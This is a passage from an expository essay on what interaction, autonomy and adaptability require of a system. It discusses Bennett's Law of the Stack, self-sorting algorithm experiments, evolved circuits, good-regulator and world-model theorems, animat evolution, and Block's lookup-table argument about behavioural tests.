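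The inequality soon requires almost nothing as it is applied down the layers. For the left-hand side to reach one million at the top, the policy one layer down needs a weakness of at least 20, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The layers below that need at least 5, 3, 2 and 1 in turn. The construction itself is stricter, because an upper layer can only combine conditions that the lower layer can already express. Bennett proves in a supplement that every statement at a higher layer has a counterpart lower down that is true in exactly the same states. The solid core of the result seems to me to be that a higher layer cannot make a distinction that the layers below it cannot make.

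### From open options to autonomy

Getting from this theorem to the downward requirement takes two further steps, and neither is easy.

One step is from weakness to autonomy. Bennett describes weakness as a measure of "optionality or autonomy" at a layer. But the policy "on" has weakness 3 whether a built-in motor opens the window or a gust of wind does. In the first case the room changes by itself, and in the second it responds to its environment. Autonomy as internal transition depends on that difference, which a count of open options doesn't measure. The difference would be hard to include in the formalism, because the formalism has no transition rules. Bennett says the account covers whether a system satisfies some standard of correctness, not how the system evolves over time.

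The other step is from open options to adaptation. Bennett summarises the theorem as showing that adaptability above depends on adaptability below, which suggests that the lower layer has to learn or change, but the proof does not require this. A stack has one policy per layer, and the inequality holds even if none of those policies ever changes. The lower layer needs latitude, and it can have a great deal of that without changing. It can also change often and have very little, like a thermostat that keeps relearning its target temperature but can only switch one heater on or off.

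Bennett also connects weakness to the free energy principle, Karl Friston's proposal that living things act to keep a quantity called variational free energy low. In the special case where all viable futures count as equally good, Bennett shows that

free energy = log₂(viable futures) − log₂(viable futures the policy leaves open)

With sixteen viable futures, a policy that leaves four open has a free energy of 4 − 2 = 2 bits, and one that leaves eight open has 1 bit. Minimising free energy is then the same as keeping as many viable futures open as possible. Bennett adds that the lower layer prevents the higher layer's free energy from falling below log₂(viable futures) − w, and infers that reducing it requires delegation.

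The corollary is true, but its floor rules nothing out. The viable futures are statements in the upper language, so there can be at most 2ʷ of them. Sixteen futures therefore need a w of at least 4, which puts the floor at 4 − 4 = 0 or lower, and free energy in this special case is never negative.

Bennett has since applied weakness to selfhood and consciousness. A doctoral thesis, Bennett (2025), develops the wider theory of stacks into an account of how to build a conscious machine. *No Selves, No Consciousness* argues that a learner which favours weak rules will develop a hierarchy of selves, starting with one that separates what the system did from what it merely observed. That separation is closer to self-government than a tally of options is, but the Law of the Stack doesn't include the claim that weak rules lead to it.

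### A fixed machine that can run any program

An older result gives reason to doubt that adaptation at a high level needs adaptation below. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that can carry out the computations of any other machine, given a description of it. An ordinary processor is close to such a machine, but its memory is limited. Its instruction set stays fixed, but it can run any learning program that fits in its memory. A language model with fixed weights can also pick up a new task from examples in its prompt.

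The Law of the Stack is compatible with the objection. A processor's fixed rules barely constrain which program it runs, so as a policy they are extremely weak, and the limit they place on the layers above is far too high to matter. The objection therefore counts only against a conclusion people are likely to draw from the theorem, that a rigid bottom layer makes the whole system rigid.

Bennett replies that mostly fixed stacks adapt inefficiently. A program in C can run much faster than the same program in Python, which sits on more layers, and a chip that engineers can rewire for one job can do that job with less energy than a general-purpose chip. Bennett concedes that even a lookup table could be competent at everything if it were large enough, and that the comparison with biology applies only to present AI systems with mostly fixed stacks.

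This argument is convincing about energy and time, although the theorem measures neither. It is harder to see why fixed hardware should need more *examples*. Suppose an adaptive device learns a task from fifty examples. If its behaviour can be computed at all, a fixed machine with enough memory can simulate it step by step. The simulation may take a thousand times as long and use far more energy, but after the same fifty examples it will give the same answers. So the choice between fixed and adaptive hardware can greatly affect speed and energy use without changing what the system can learn from its data.

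The evidence Bennett cites doesn't separate these drawbacks. In earlier experiments, a learner that preferred weak policies outperformed one that preferred simple ones by 110–500%. This supports choosing weak policies, but the experiments compared ways of choosing a policy, not kinds of lower layer. Human brain cells connected to a computer have also learned to play the video game Pong from notably fewer samples than reinforcement learning programs. The cells and the programs have different lower layers, but they also differ in nearly every other way.

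### Parts that can no longer agree

Bennett makes a separate argument about wholes and their parts. Two cells and the organ they form share one vocabulary, so they are on the same layer. The cells have a *collective identity* if at least one policy is correct for both of them.

Suppose that three cells can live with these policies:

- Cell 1 can follow a, b or c.
- Cell 2 can follow b, c or d.
- Cell 3 can follow c, d or e.

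Policy c is the only one that suits all three cells. If a command from above forbids c, each cell still has two policies left, but none suits all three. Cells 1 and 2 can continue together with b if they drop cell 3, and cells 2 and 3 can continue with d if they drop cell 1. Bennett explicitly draws an analogy to cancer, in which cells stop working toward the body's shared goals and pursue their own. The analogy builds on work that treats cancer partly as a breakdown in the electrical signals between cells. Bennett recommends removing every constraint a system can do without, so that bad conditions are less likely to eliminate the last common policy.

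Before the command, the cells had a common policy available, but nothing made them choose it. Cell 1 could have followed a while cell 3 followed e. A much stricter command that left every cell only c would have guaranteed agreement. The collective breaks up when the cells lose the policy they share, and how tightly the whole controls its parts is a poor guide to whether that happens. Bennett accepts that constraints can also be too loose to produce the collective behaviour a designer wants.

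Bennett uses the analogy to suggest that regulations on AI may over-constrain systems and so cause the rogue behaviour they were meant to prevent. As a parallel, Bennett mentions a survey of 3,306 Germans in which restrictions to promote carbon-neutral living provoked strong resistance because people felt they limited freedom. Bennett calls these remarks speculative and adds that deciding which constraints are "strictly necessary" is a value judgement. One cannot tell from the mathematics whether a proposed rule would remove the last common policy or only some of the ways to disagree.

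### Numbers that sort themselves

Simulations can at least show what delegation to simple parts achieves. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) removed the central controller from three textbook methods for sorting a list of numbers. Each number became a "cell" with its own thread and its own rule. In bubble sort, a cell checks its two neighbours and swaps with one if the pair is out of order. In insertion sort, a cell can read the values of all the cells to its left but swaps only with its left neighbour. In selection sort, a cell has a target position, at first the far left, and takes it if the cell already there has a larger value.

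All three versions sorted lists of 100 numbers. Counting comparisons and swaps, the self-sorting versions of bubble and insertion sort needed 1.5 and 2.03 times fewer steps than the centrally controlled ones, probably because a cell stops making comparisons once it is in place. Self-sorting selection sort needed 1.17 times more steps and about eleven times as many swaps.

When they counted only swaps, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between local and central control for bubble and insertion sort. This is because swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order corrects exactly one pair, so any method that sorts by such swaps needs as many swaps as there are pairs in the wrong order, under either kind of control. A shuffled list of 100 numbers has on average 100 × 99 ÷ 4 = 2,475 such pairs, and the self-sorting versions averaged 2,448.8 and 2,482.8 swaps.

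The more interesting results came from runs with damaged cells. Some could not start a move but could be moved by other cells, and some could not move at all. Zhang and colleagues counted the cells still out of order relative to their left neighbour at the end of each run, and averaged the counts over 100 runs.

| Self-sorting rule | Type of damaged cell | One damaged | Two damaged | Three damaged |
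|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | Others can move it | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
| Selection | Others can move it | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Bubble | Nothing can move it | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection | Nothing can move it | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

All of the self-sorting versions made fewer errors than their centrally controlled counterparts. Bubble sort did best when other cells could move the damaged ones, and selection sort did best when they could not. A controller designed to detect broken cells and plan around them would have been a stronger baseline than a textbook algorithm written as if every move succeeds.

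Zhang and colleagues also report that the lists could become temporarily less sorted and then more sorted than before, an ability they call *delayed gratification*. They measured how sorted a list was by the share of cells in the right order relative to their left neighbour, and scored each temporary drop against the rise that followed. For self-sorting bubble sort, the average score rose from 0.24 with no damaged cells to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. The score for insertion sort also rose, from 1.1 to 1.19, but selection sort showed no such trend. Because the rules contain no step for checking progress, Zhang and colleagues see this as the beginning of a problem-solving ability that nobody programmed.

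Whether the list goes backwards depends on how we measure order. One measure counts the first cell and every cell whose number is not smaller than the one to its left. By this measure, the list 3, 4, 1, 2 has three of its four cells in order. Swapping the 4 and the 1 gives 3, 1, 4, 2, which has only two in order, so the list looks less sorted. But the number of wrong pairs, meaning any two numbers in the list with the larger one first, has fallen from four to three. Every swap in bubble and insertion sort puts one pair right, so this number never rises. The link with damage is still a real regularity, but the detour exists only at one level of abstraction, much as MENACE's adaptability did.

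In other runs, Zhang and colleagues mixed cells with different rules. When all the cells had the same target order, the lists still sorted completely. Cells with the same rule also tended to cluster during sorting, although no cell could detect another's rule. In a mix of bubble and selection cells, the share of cells next to one of their own kind peaked at 0.72, compared with 0.65 in a control where the two "kinds" had identical rules. A difference in speed probably explains much of this clustering. When half the cells sorted upwards and the other half downwards, no arrangement could meet both goals, which is the situation in Bennett's analogy. The lists settled into a stalemate without anything breaking away, and were between 38% and 74% sorted depending on the mix.

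These cells never change their rule, so by the definition of adaptability used here they are interactive but don't adapt. The list as a whole still copes with damage that its rules make no provision for. This gives some support to delegating control and to the view that a whole can have abilities its parts lack, but not to the idea that the parts must themselves adapt. The whole experiment was also a Python program, with a main thread to start and monitor the cells, so fixed lower layers did not prevent the result.

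### Evolution with competent cells and real circuits

Capable parts may help more over many generations than within one lifetime. Hartl, Risi and Levin (2024) tested this in *Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials with Collective Problem-Solving Intelligence*. They used *neural cellular automata*, which are grids of cells that each use a small neural network to update their state based on the states around them. An evolutionary algorithm selected grids for how well they assembled themselves into a target pattern.

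The experiment varied how reliably cells could carry out their own decisions, from no competence, where evolution had to specify the pattern directly, to perfect regulation of their own states. Evolution was much faster with competent cells, and the evolved grids also performed well when the system's parameters or even the goal changed. This is likely because competent cells can repair errors caused by mutations as the pattern grows, while errors in a directly specified pattern go uncorrected.

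This is better evidence than the sorting experiment that capable parts help adaptation, because Hartl and colleagues varied how competent the cells were and observed how the adaptation of the whole lineage changed. But competence again means carrying out a rule well. Each cell's rule is fixed while the pattern forms, and evolution changes it only between generations. The result fits the claim that adaptation is *easier* with competent parts, but a simulation on a standard computer cannot show that adaptation needs adaptable hardware.

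That requires letting the hardware change. In 1996, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex did this with a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose connections a computer can reset. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone, using a ten-by-ten corner of the chip and no clock. A genetic algorithm began with 50 random configurations, tested each on the real chip, kept and recombined the better ones, and repeated the process for about 5,000 generations.

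The final circuit performed the task using fewer than half of the hundred available cells. Some of these cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. The circuit apparently relied on physical effects in the silicon that a digital description of the chip leaves out. As a result, it worked less well on another part of the same chip, or at temperatures outside the range in which it had evolved. Engineers normally avoid this by keeping the lower layers fixed and predictable, so that a design that works on one chip will work on the next.

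Of these cases, Thompson's result best supports Bennett's claim about efficiency. It also limits the argument from universal machines, because simulating only the chip's logic gates would have missed effects the circuit relied on. A fixed machine would have to simulate the chip's physics as well. But an ordinary computer with a fixed program, not the chip itself, selected every configuration, and the circuit stayed the same once evolution had finished.

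Bennett proposes a more direct comparison between two learners that have the same goal at the top layer, where only one can reconfigure its firmware, routing or physical form. The experiment would measure how quickly each adapts when the environment changes. If adaptable hardware saved only energy and time, both learners would need about the same number of examples. If the learner with adaptable hardware also needed fewer examples, the reply to the fixed-machine objection would be much stronger than it is now.

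## What a system must contain to interact and adapt by itself

Bennett's theorem limits what a layer can express, but it does not determine what a system must contain to interact, change by itself and adapt. Part of the answer follows from the definitions of those three properties, and the rest depends on how well the system must perform.

### What the definitions require

To interact, a system needs a way for the environment to affect it and a way to affect the environment. It doesn't need memory. A doorbell that rings while somebody holds the button has an input, an output and only one internal state.

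Autonomy needs at least two states, because otherwise there is nothing to change. It also needs a source of change other than the inputs that the observer records. This source can be the way the parts are connected, even if no part changes by itself. An example is a ring of three inverters, which are electronic gates that output 1 when they receive 0 and 0 when they receive 1. Each gate changes only in response to the gate before it, but the ring can never settle. If the first gate output 1, the second would have to output 0 and the third 1, and the first would then have to output 0. With a steady power supply, the values keep changing without any signal from outside. Chip designers use such rings as simple clocks.

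The number of states a system has limits what it can do alone. If a machine with n states follows a fixed rule and gets no input, it must return to an earlier state within n steps, and from then on it repeats itself.

An adaptable system needs a rule that its interactions can change. In practice, it needs a store with at least two settings that make the system behave differently, such as the beads in MENACE's boxes. Like MENACE, the system is adaptable only at levels of description that leave out what the store contains.

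The definition doesn't require the changes to be improvements, so even a greasy knife strip could qualify. To improve, a system also needs a signal that reflects how well it is doing. If it has only two rules, a signal that the current one is wrong is enough, because there is only one alternative. If it has more, the signal must also indicate which way to change, or the system has to try the alternatives and remember how well each one worked.

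### A heating controller

Suppose a controller reads the temperature of a room once an hour as cold, cool, mild or warm and turns a heater on or off. With four readings and two outputs, it could follow any of 2⁴ = 16 fixed rules. If it heats when the room is cold or cool, its output depends only on the current reading, so it needs only one state.

A common thermostat design avoids frequent switching by keeping the heater on until the room is warm and then off until it is cold. At temperatures in between, whether the heater is on depends on which extreme came last, so the thermostat needs two states. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, describes such a thermostat and calls it automated but not autonomous. It also isn't autonomous in the sense of internal transition, because its state changes only when the temperature does.

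Suppose the first controller also has a clock, and heats the room only when it is cold and the time is between 23:00 and 07:00. The clock's steps don't depend on the temperature, and most of them leave the heater as it was, so the controller makes internal transitions. It needs 24 states, one for each hour. If two hours shared a state, the controller would follow the same schedule after both, but each hour has a different schedule ahead of it.

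Finally, we add two buttons, "too cold" and "too warm", and a stored set point of 1, 2 or 3. During the day, the set point is the number of readings, starting from the coldest, at which the controller heats. At night, that number is one lower. Pressing "too cold" raises the set point by one and pressing "too warm" lowers it by one, but it always stays between 1 and 3. Any of the three set points can occur at any hour, so there are 24 × 3 = 72 states.

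| Controller | States | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed rule with two modes | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed rule with a clock | 24 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learned set point, no clock | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learned set point with a clock | 72 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column is for an observer who doesn't record the set point. The fourth row shows that a system can adapt without being autonomous, since a controller with buttons and no clock changes its rule only when somebody presses a button.

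Most writers on autonomous machines require more than this. Sifakis lists five functions: interpreting sensor data, updating a model of the environment, choosing among goals, planning, and adapting one's own behaviour. An agent needs at least one of them to count as autonomous and is fully autonomous if it performs all five without human help. The clock, which makes the controller autonomous in the weaker sense, contributes nothing by this standard. The learned set point is at most a very simple case of self-adaptation.

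*Challenges for Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Gomila and Müller, 2012) defines a cognitive system as one that learns from its own experience and uses what it has learned flexibly to achieve its own goals. The controller has no goals of its own. It would not need the buttons if it had an internal standard of success, such as low fuel use, but its designer would have chosen that standard too.

### Where the control comes from

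Wheeler takes three features of autonomy from Boden (1993), who proposed them in *Autonomy and Artificiality* to reconcile two intuitions. According to Boden, classical AI researchers tended to think that an agent loses autonomy when its surroundings determine what it does, while researchers in artificial life and reactive robotics tended to think that an agent is a puppet if it follows a plan made in advance. Boden reconciles these views by treating autonomy as a matter of degree in each feature.

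The heating controller has little of any of them. With a fixed rule, it has no inner mechanism that depends on its history, and with a learned set point it has only a very simple one. The controller didn't generate this mechanism. Its experience determines the current set point, but the designer decided that there would be a set point, that it would have three values and that a press would move it by one step. To reflect on the mechanism and modify it, the controller would have to keep some record of its adjustments. It could then detect, for instance, that two people were pressing opposite buttons, and stop adjusting.

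Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, also look at the source of control, but in physical terms. On their theory, a thing pursues a goal when a larger structure, which they call a *field*, guides it from outside. For example, polarised light in the sky keeps a dung beetle moving in a straight line away from a dung pile, over stones and through grass. When experimenters used shields to block beetles' view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile. The beetle steers with its own nerves and muscles, but the information about direction comes from the sky.

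On this theory, an agent contains the fields that guide it. A swimmer caught in a rip current moves away from the shore, but the current directs the movement. Another swimmer may head the same way to escape noisy children. In that case a large pattern of brain activity, the wish for quiet, directs a motor centre nested within it, which directs the muscles. Babcock and McShea hold that an agent's degree of agency depends on how many such fields it contains and how deeply they are nested. A rock falling down a well contains none, and a bacterium that swims towards food contains a few.

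In the learning controller, the buttons change the set point, the set point and the clock select a rule, and the rule switches the heater. This is also a chain of control, but the clock doesn't surround the switch, whereas Babcock and McShea's fields are larger than the things they guide and surround them. If nesting in the logic of the design were enough, an engineer could increase agency by stacking supervisors that each adjust one number in the supervisor below. Whether the nesting is physical or logical, control runs from the larger structure to the smaller ones, so more agency in the whole doesn't require more self-government in its parts.

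### Whether a good regulator needs a model

Another approach is to ask what structure a system needs to do its job well. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their set-up, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the two together produce an outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. They proved that a good regulator without unnecessary complexity always gives the same response to the same state, and they counted this assignment of responses to states as a model of the system.

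This is a very weak sense of "model". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the regulator may give the same response to every state. Suppose a room always ends up at 20° if the heater stays on, whatever temperature it started at. A heater stuck on is then a perfect regulator and therefore a model of the room, although it contains no information about the room. A heater that always left the room at 5° would do equally well, because the theorem's standard is only how predictable the outcome is. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the proof covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity, not "every" good regulator as the original paper's title claims.

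The theorem is still thought to show more than it does. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, accepts that effective regulation requires an internal model and that a thermostat has one. It objects only to the inference that a system with a model is conscious.

Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, which does cover every good regulator. They describe an agent by its states, the action it takes in each state, and a rule that gives its next state from the current one and the latest sensor value. An observer chooses a *good set* of combined states of agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some collection of combined states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired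 with it in this collection.

The fixed controller illustrates this. In this formalism the action depends only on the agent's state, so the controller needs two states, On and Off. Suppose an hour of heating raises the room's temperature by one reading, an hour without heating lowers it by one, and the good readings are cool and mild. If the controller is On in a cool room, the room becomes mild and the controller goes Off. The room then becomes cool and the controller goes On again. Because the pair alternates forever between (On, cool) and (Off, mild), the observer can interpret On as the belief that the room is cool and Off as the belief that it is mild. The beliefs also change as they should, because someone who knew the room was cool and the heater was on would expect it to be mild next.

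But a doorstop also has a model under this theorem. It has one state, so its only, unchanging "belief" is that the door is somewhere in the range where the doorstop works. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call such models trivial. They also stress that the observer chooses the agent's boundary, its goal and the interpretation, so the model depends on the observer as much as on the system. Good regulation therefore doesn't require any particular amount of inner structure, because the environment sometimes provides most of the regulation, as the floor does for a doorstop.

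### A model that others can recover from behaviour

Richens and colleagues get a stronger result by asking for more than one kind of success. "World model" has many meanings, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among them. Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Their theorem has these assumptions:

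- The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. Its probabilities don't change over time.
- The agent sees the whole state, and its action depends only on the history so far and the goal it has been given.
- A goal may consist of up to n subgoals in sequence, or of a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

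Someone who knows only how the agent acts for each goal can then estimate every P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the proof, an experimenter offers the agent choices. Suppose a boiler lights on 80% of attempts. The agent's goal is to try it ten times and have it light either at most k times or more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these alternatives. If k is 7, "more than 7" is the better choice, with a 68% chance. If k is 8, "at most 8" is better, with a 62% chance. An ideal agent therefore changes its choice when k rises from 7 to 8, and the experimenter can infer that the boiler lights about eight times in ten. Less capable agents may switch at slightly different points, and the error bound accounts for this.

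| True probability P | Length of goals n | Shortfall δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 | 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

The third row describes an agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one. If it can do this for goals with a thousand steps, its behaviour is enough to estimate P quite accurately. In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability, so a capable agent may have no useful information about rare events.

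The need for a model comes from goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent that aims only at the next state need not reveal anything about a transition probability, which could still be anywhere between 0 and 1.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

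*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is less than one half. This limit is needed because an agent can choose between two alternatives by tossing a coin and still do at least half as well as the best agent, and such choices reveal nothing. The paper also shows that far fewer goals are enough, since each needs to offer only two sequences to choose from.

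The other extension, to agents that can't see the whole state, is less impressive than it sounds, because an ideal agent can achieve the goals used in the proof by committing to one alternative and then moving at random, which eventually takes it to every state. Only the first choice depends on the probabilities. The goals refer to hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without a model, and that the result might fail if the agent also had to achieve its goals quickly.

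All these results concern the policy, the full mapping from histories and goals to actions. A huge lookup table with the right entries would contain a world model in this sense without calculating anything. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Wide competence therefore requires information about the environment, but these results don't show what form that information takes inside the system.

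### Networks that evolved to catch blocks

Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) also looked at the form in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*. Their "animats" are simulated creatures in a game like Tetris, in which blocks drift sideways as they fall and the animat must catch some sizes and avoid others. An animat is three units wide and has two sensors with a gap between them, four hidden elements and two motors. Every element is either on or off and follows a fixed logical rule. Each task had 50 evolutionary runs. Each run started from 100 animats with no connections and lasted 60,000 generations, and animats were selected for the share of 128 blocks they handled correctly.

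The tasks differed in how much an animat had to remember. A block of size 3 can cover both sensors at once and a block of size 1 cannot, so in the first task a single sensor reading can distinguish them. The animat still needs memory to tell which way the block is moving. In the second task neither size covers both sensors, so the animat has to combine readings over time. The fourth task requires a memory of at least three time steps.

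Albantakis and colleagues called a network *integrated* if its hidden elements influenced one another in loops, so that dividing it into parts would always disrupt how it works. In a *modular* network, signals run one way, except that an element may feed back to itself.

| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average success | Best modular network | Best integrated network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
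| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 96.1% | 100%, briefly |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 89.8% | 97.7% |

In the first task, 13 runs ended with perfect animats, of which seven were modular and six were integrated. In the second task, 22 runs ended with perfect animats, and 16 of those were integrated. No run ended perfectly in the fourth task, but all eight that exceeded 90% had integrated networks. The average correlation between integration and success within a run rose from 0.11 in the first task to 0.50 in the fourth.

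Integration depended on the body as well as the environment. When Albantakis and colleagues disabled one sensor and repeated the first task, sensor input from a single moment was no longer enough, and the animats evolved more integrated networks than those with two sensors. Disabling one motor also increased integration, since the animat had to coordinate its movements over a longer time.

These results support the need for memory more strongly than the need for integration. With only one hidden element, the best animat scored 92.2% in the first task and 75% in the second. But the modular animats that solved the first task perfectly had two hidden elements, each feeding back only to itself, so they had memory without integration. Albantakis and colleagues accept that a modular network could in principle solve any of these tasks with enough elements and time. *Fitness and neural complexity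 of animats exposed to environmental change* (Albantakis and Tononi, 2015) attributes the advantage of integrated networks to fitting more mechanisms into the same number of nodes and connections. This economy may be unnecessary in a large computer, which is not limited to four hidden elements as the animats were.

Evolution can also remove structure. Boden describes simulated robots that started with both whiskers and eyes. If their task didn't require whiskers, the connections to the whiskers could disappear, and the eyes could take over the units the whiskers had used.

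### Simon's ant and the trouble with counting

Even if a hard environment can favour a complex interior, complex behaviour need not come from one. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave a well-known example in 1969. In Boden's account, Simon described an ant whose path to its nest or food is erratic because it reacts simply and immediately to each obstacle, so the complexity of the path comes from the ground. Simon thought that much human skill was similar and that specific cues in the surroundings trigger much of what people do in chess, arithmetic and typing.

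The same is true of the fixed heating controller, which has one state. If people in the house open the front door at odd times, its switching on and off will look irregular. To find out how much the interior contributes to irregular behavior, someone would have to keep the surroundings the same and see what still varies, for instance by putting the ant on a smooth floor.

Even someone who can look inside a system may be misled by counting its states. If the heating controller learns a separate set point for each hour of the day, it has 24 × 3²⁴ states, or about 6.8 trillion, although 43 bits of memory can hold them. That is 94 billion times as many as the version with one set point has, but the controller still only keeps time, reads the temperature and adjusts to button presses.

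López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) argue more generally in *A Matter of Time* that counting components can't settle whether something is an agent. They start from a model of a cell that makes its own machinery, reads instructions, and senses and responds to its surroundings, then remove these relations step by step. Without sensing and response, the system still maintains itself but can't adjust how it interacts with its environment. One of the simpler systems keeps traces of its earlier products but doesn't renew its own machinery. Another renews its machinery but lacks some of the first system's relations. Because neither includes everything in the other, the systems form a partial order and can't all be ranked on a single scale.

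On their account, a system is autonomous when it regenerates the constraints it depends on. Agency begins when such a system also adjusts its behaviour in anticipation of what may happen, using an internal structure that it produced itself. A thermostat corrects errors, but its designer has specified what it measures, what it controls and what counts as success. They don't restrict agency to living things, and a synthetic system could qualify if it produced and maintained these features itself.

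López-Díaz and Gershenson deny that more parts or levels automatically mean more agency, which conflicts with Babcock and McShea's measure. Depth of control is more informative than a count of parts, because a heap of unconnected switches has many parts but no depth. But it still combines several capacities that can occur separately into one measure. For example, a shallow controller with a single set point can learn, even though a deep stack of controllers may be unable to change any of its rules.

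### What autonomy at one level requires

Some capacities a system may have follow from its properties at a single level, while others follow only from a requirement on its lower levels or parts.

| What the system must contain | What requires it |
|---|---|
| An input and an output | Interactivity |
| At least two states | Autonomy at the level in use |
| A stored rule that interactions can alter | Adaptability at the level in use |
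| A signal about success | Adapting for the better |
| Memory of earlier inputs | Tasks for which the current input is not enough |
| Information about the effects of actions | Success at a wide range of goals with several steps |
| A source of change inside the system | Autonomy at a lower level that records every input |
| Parts that change by themselves | A downward requirement applied to parts |
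| Parts with goals of their own | A stronger requirement on parts, such as Beer's |

Nothing in the first six rows depends on autonomy at lower levels of description, though some of it has consequences at those levels. For example, if an agent's policy encodes a world model, a sufficiently detailed description of the agent must include that information, because two agents identical in every detail would follow the same policy. But a system can store information without changing by itself, as a printed timetable does.

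A system can be autonomous at a higher level even if its source of change is outside it. If the heating controller's clock counts cycles of the mains current, the controller, like the mains-driven lamp, is autonomous only at levels that leave those cycles out. Only a downward requirement that extends to a level with all the inputs rules out an external source of change.

A system can meet even this stricter requirement without its parts meeting it. Described at the level of its gates, the ring of inverters changes without any outside signal, but each gate only responds to the one before it. The networks that were best at catching blocks also consisted entirely of elements with fixed rules.

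## Whether behaviour alone can show that autonomy is genuine

A lookup table with the right entries can contain a world model without calculating anything. The philosopher Ned Block used such a table to argue that we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system is intelligent. The same argument may apply to autonomy, at least if autonomy means that a system works out for itself what to do.

### A table that can hold a conversation

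Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block grants the test's defenders an improved version, which defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, and then describes a machine that has this capacity. Programmers list everything a judge could type first and write one sensible reply to each remark. They do the same for everything the judge could type next, and continue until the table covers an hour of conversation. During the test, the machine looks up the conversation so far and types the stored reply. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever thing it says.

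Block compares the machine to someone who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. The moves are brilliant but are not evidence of the copier's own ability.

The lookup table can also imitate learning. In an example from *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013), the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. The machine answers correctly because the table has a separate branch for every name. Only the machine's place in the table has changed, though a user would think it had learned something. Similarly, someone who can see MENACE's beads would see that its rule stays the same.

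Autonomy as internal transition, where a system changes state without input, is harder to fake with a lookup table. The programmers could add entries for silence, so that the machine prints "Are you still there?" when the judge has typed nothing for five minutes. But then the machine needs a clock, and the clock's steps are internal transitions. If the observer has recorded every input, a machine that breaks a silence really does change by itself. The table can fake only the richer kind of autonomy, in which a system works out its own decisions.

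### How large the table would be

Block uses the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and assumes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The table needs fewer entries than that, because it stores only one reply to each sequence of remarks by the judge.

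| Remarks by the judge | Replies needed for the last remark |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| 2 | 10³⁰ |
| 3 | 10⁴⁵ |
| 4 | 10⁶⁰ |
| 50 | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

At 100 bytes a reply, the first row takes 100 petabytes, which a large data centre could hold. The fourth row needs more replies than the Earth has atoms. McDermott allows the judge longer messages, up to 500 characters, and estimates about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages per turn. Fifty turns would then need (10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰ = 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ entries, although McDermott gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰.

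Given these numbers, no real system can get through a long, open conversation by looking up every reply. A system that does well in one must generate replies, so its behaviour is good evidence that it is not just a lookup table. The behaviour is weaker evidence about how the system generates its replies. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines, picked out keywords and turned them into questions, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

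A lookup table for a narrow task can be small enough to build. MENACE plays noughts and crosses with only about 300 matchboxes. Behaviour therefore reveals more about an agent's internal workings when the behaviour covers a wider range of situations.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence *is*. That reply works against a definition of intelligence, but not against someone who uses conversation as ordinary evidence of it, as a doctor uses a temperature reading. *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends behavioural tests and calls memorisation the best argument against them. It introduces a paper by the same author, "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines", whose title states its conclusion.

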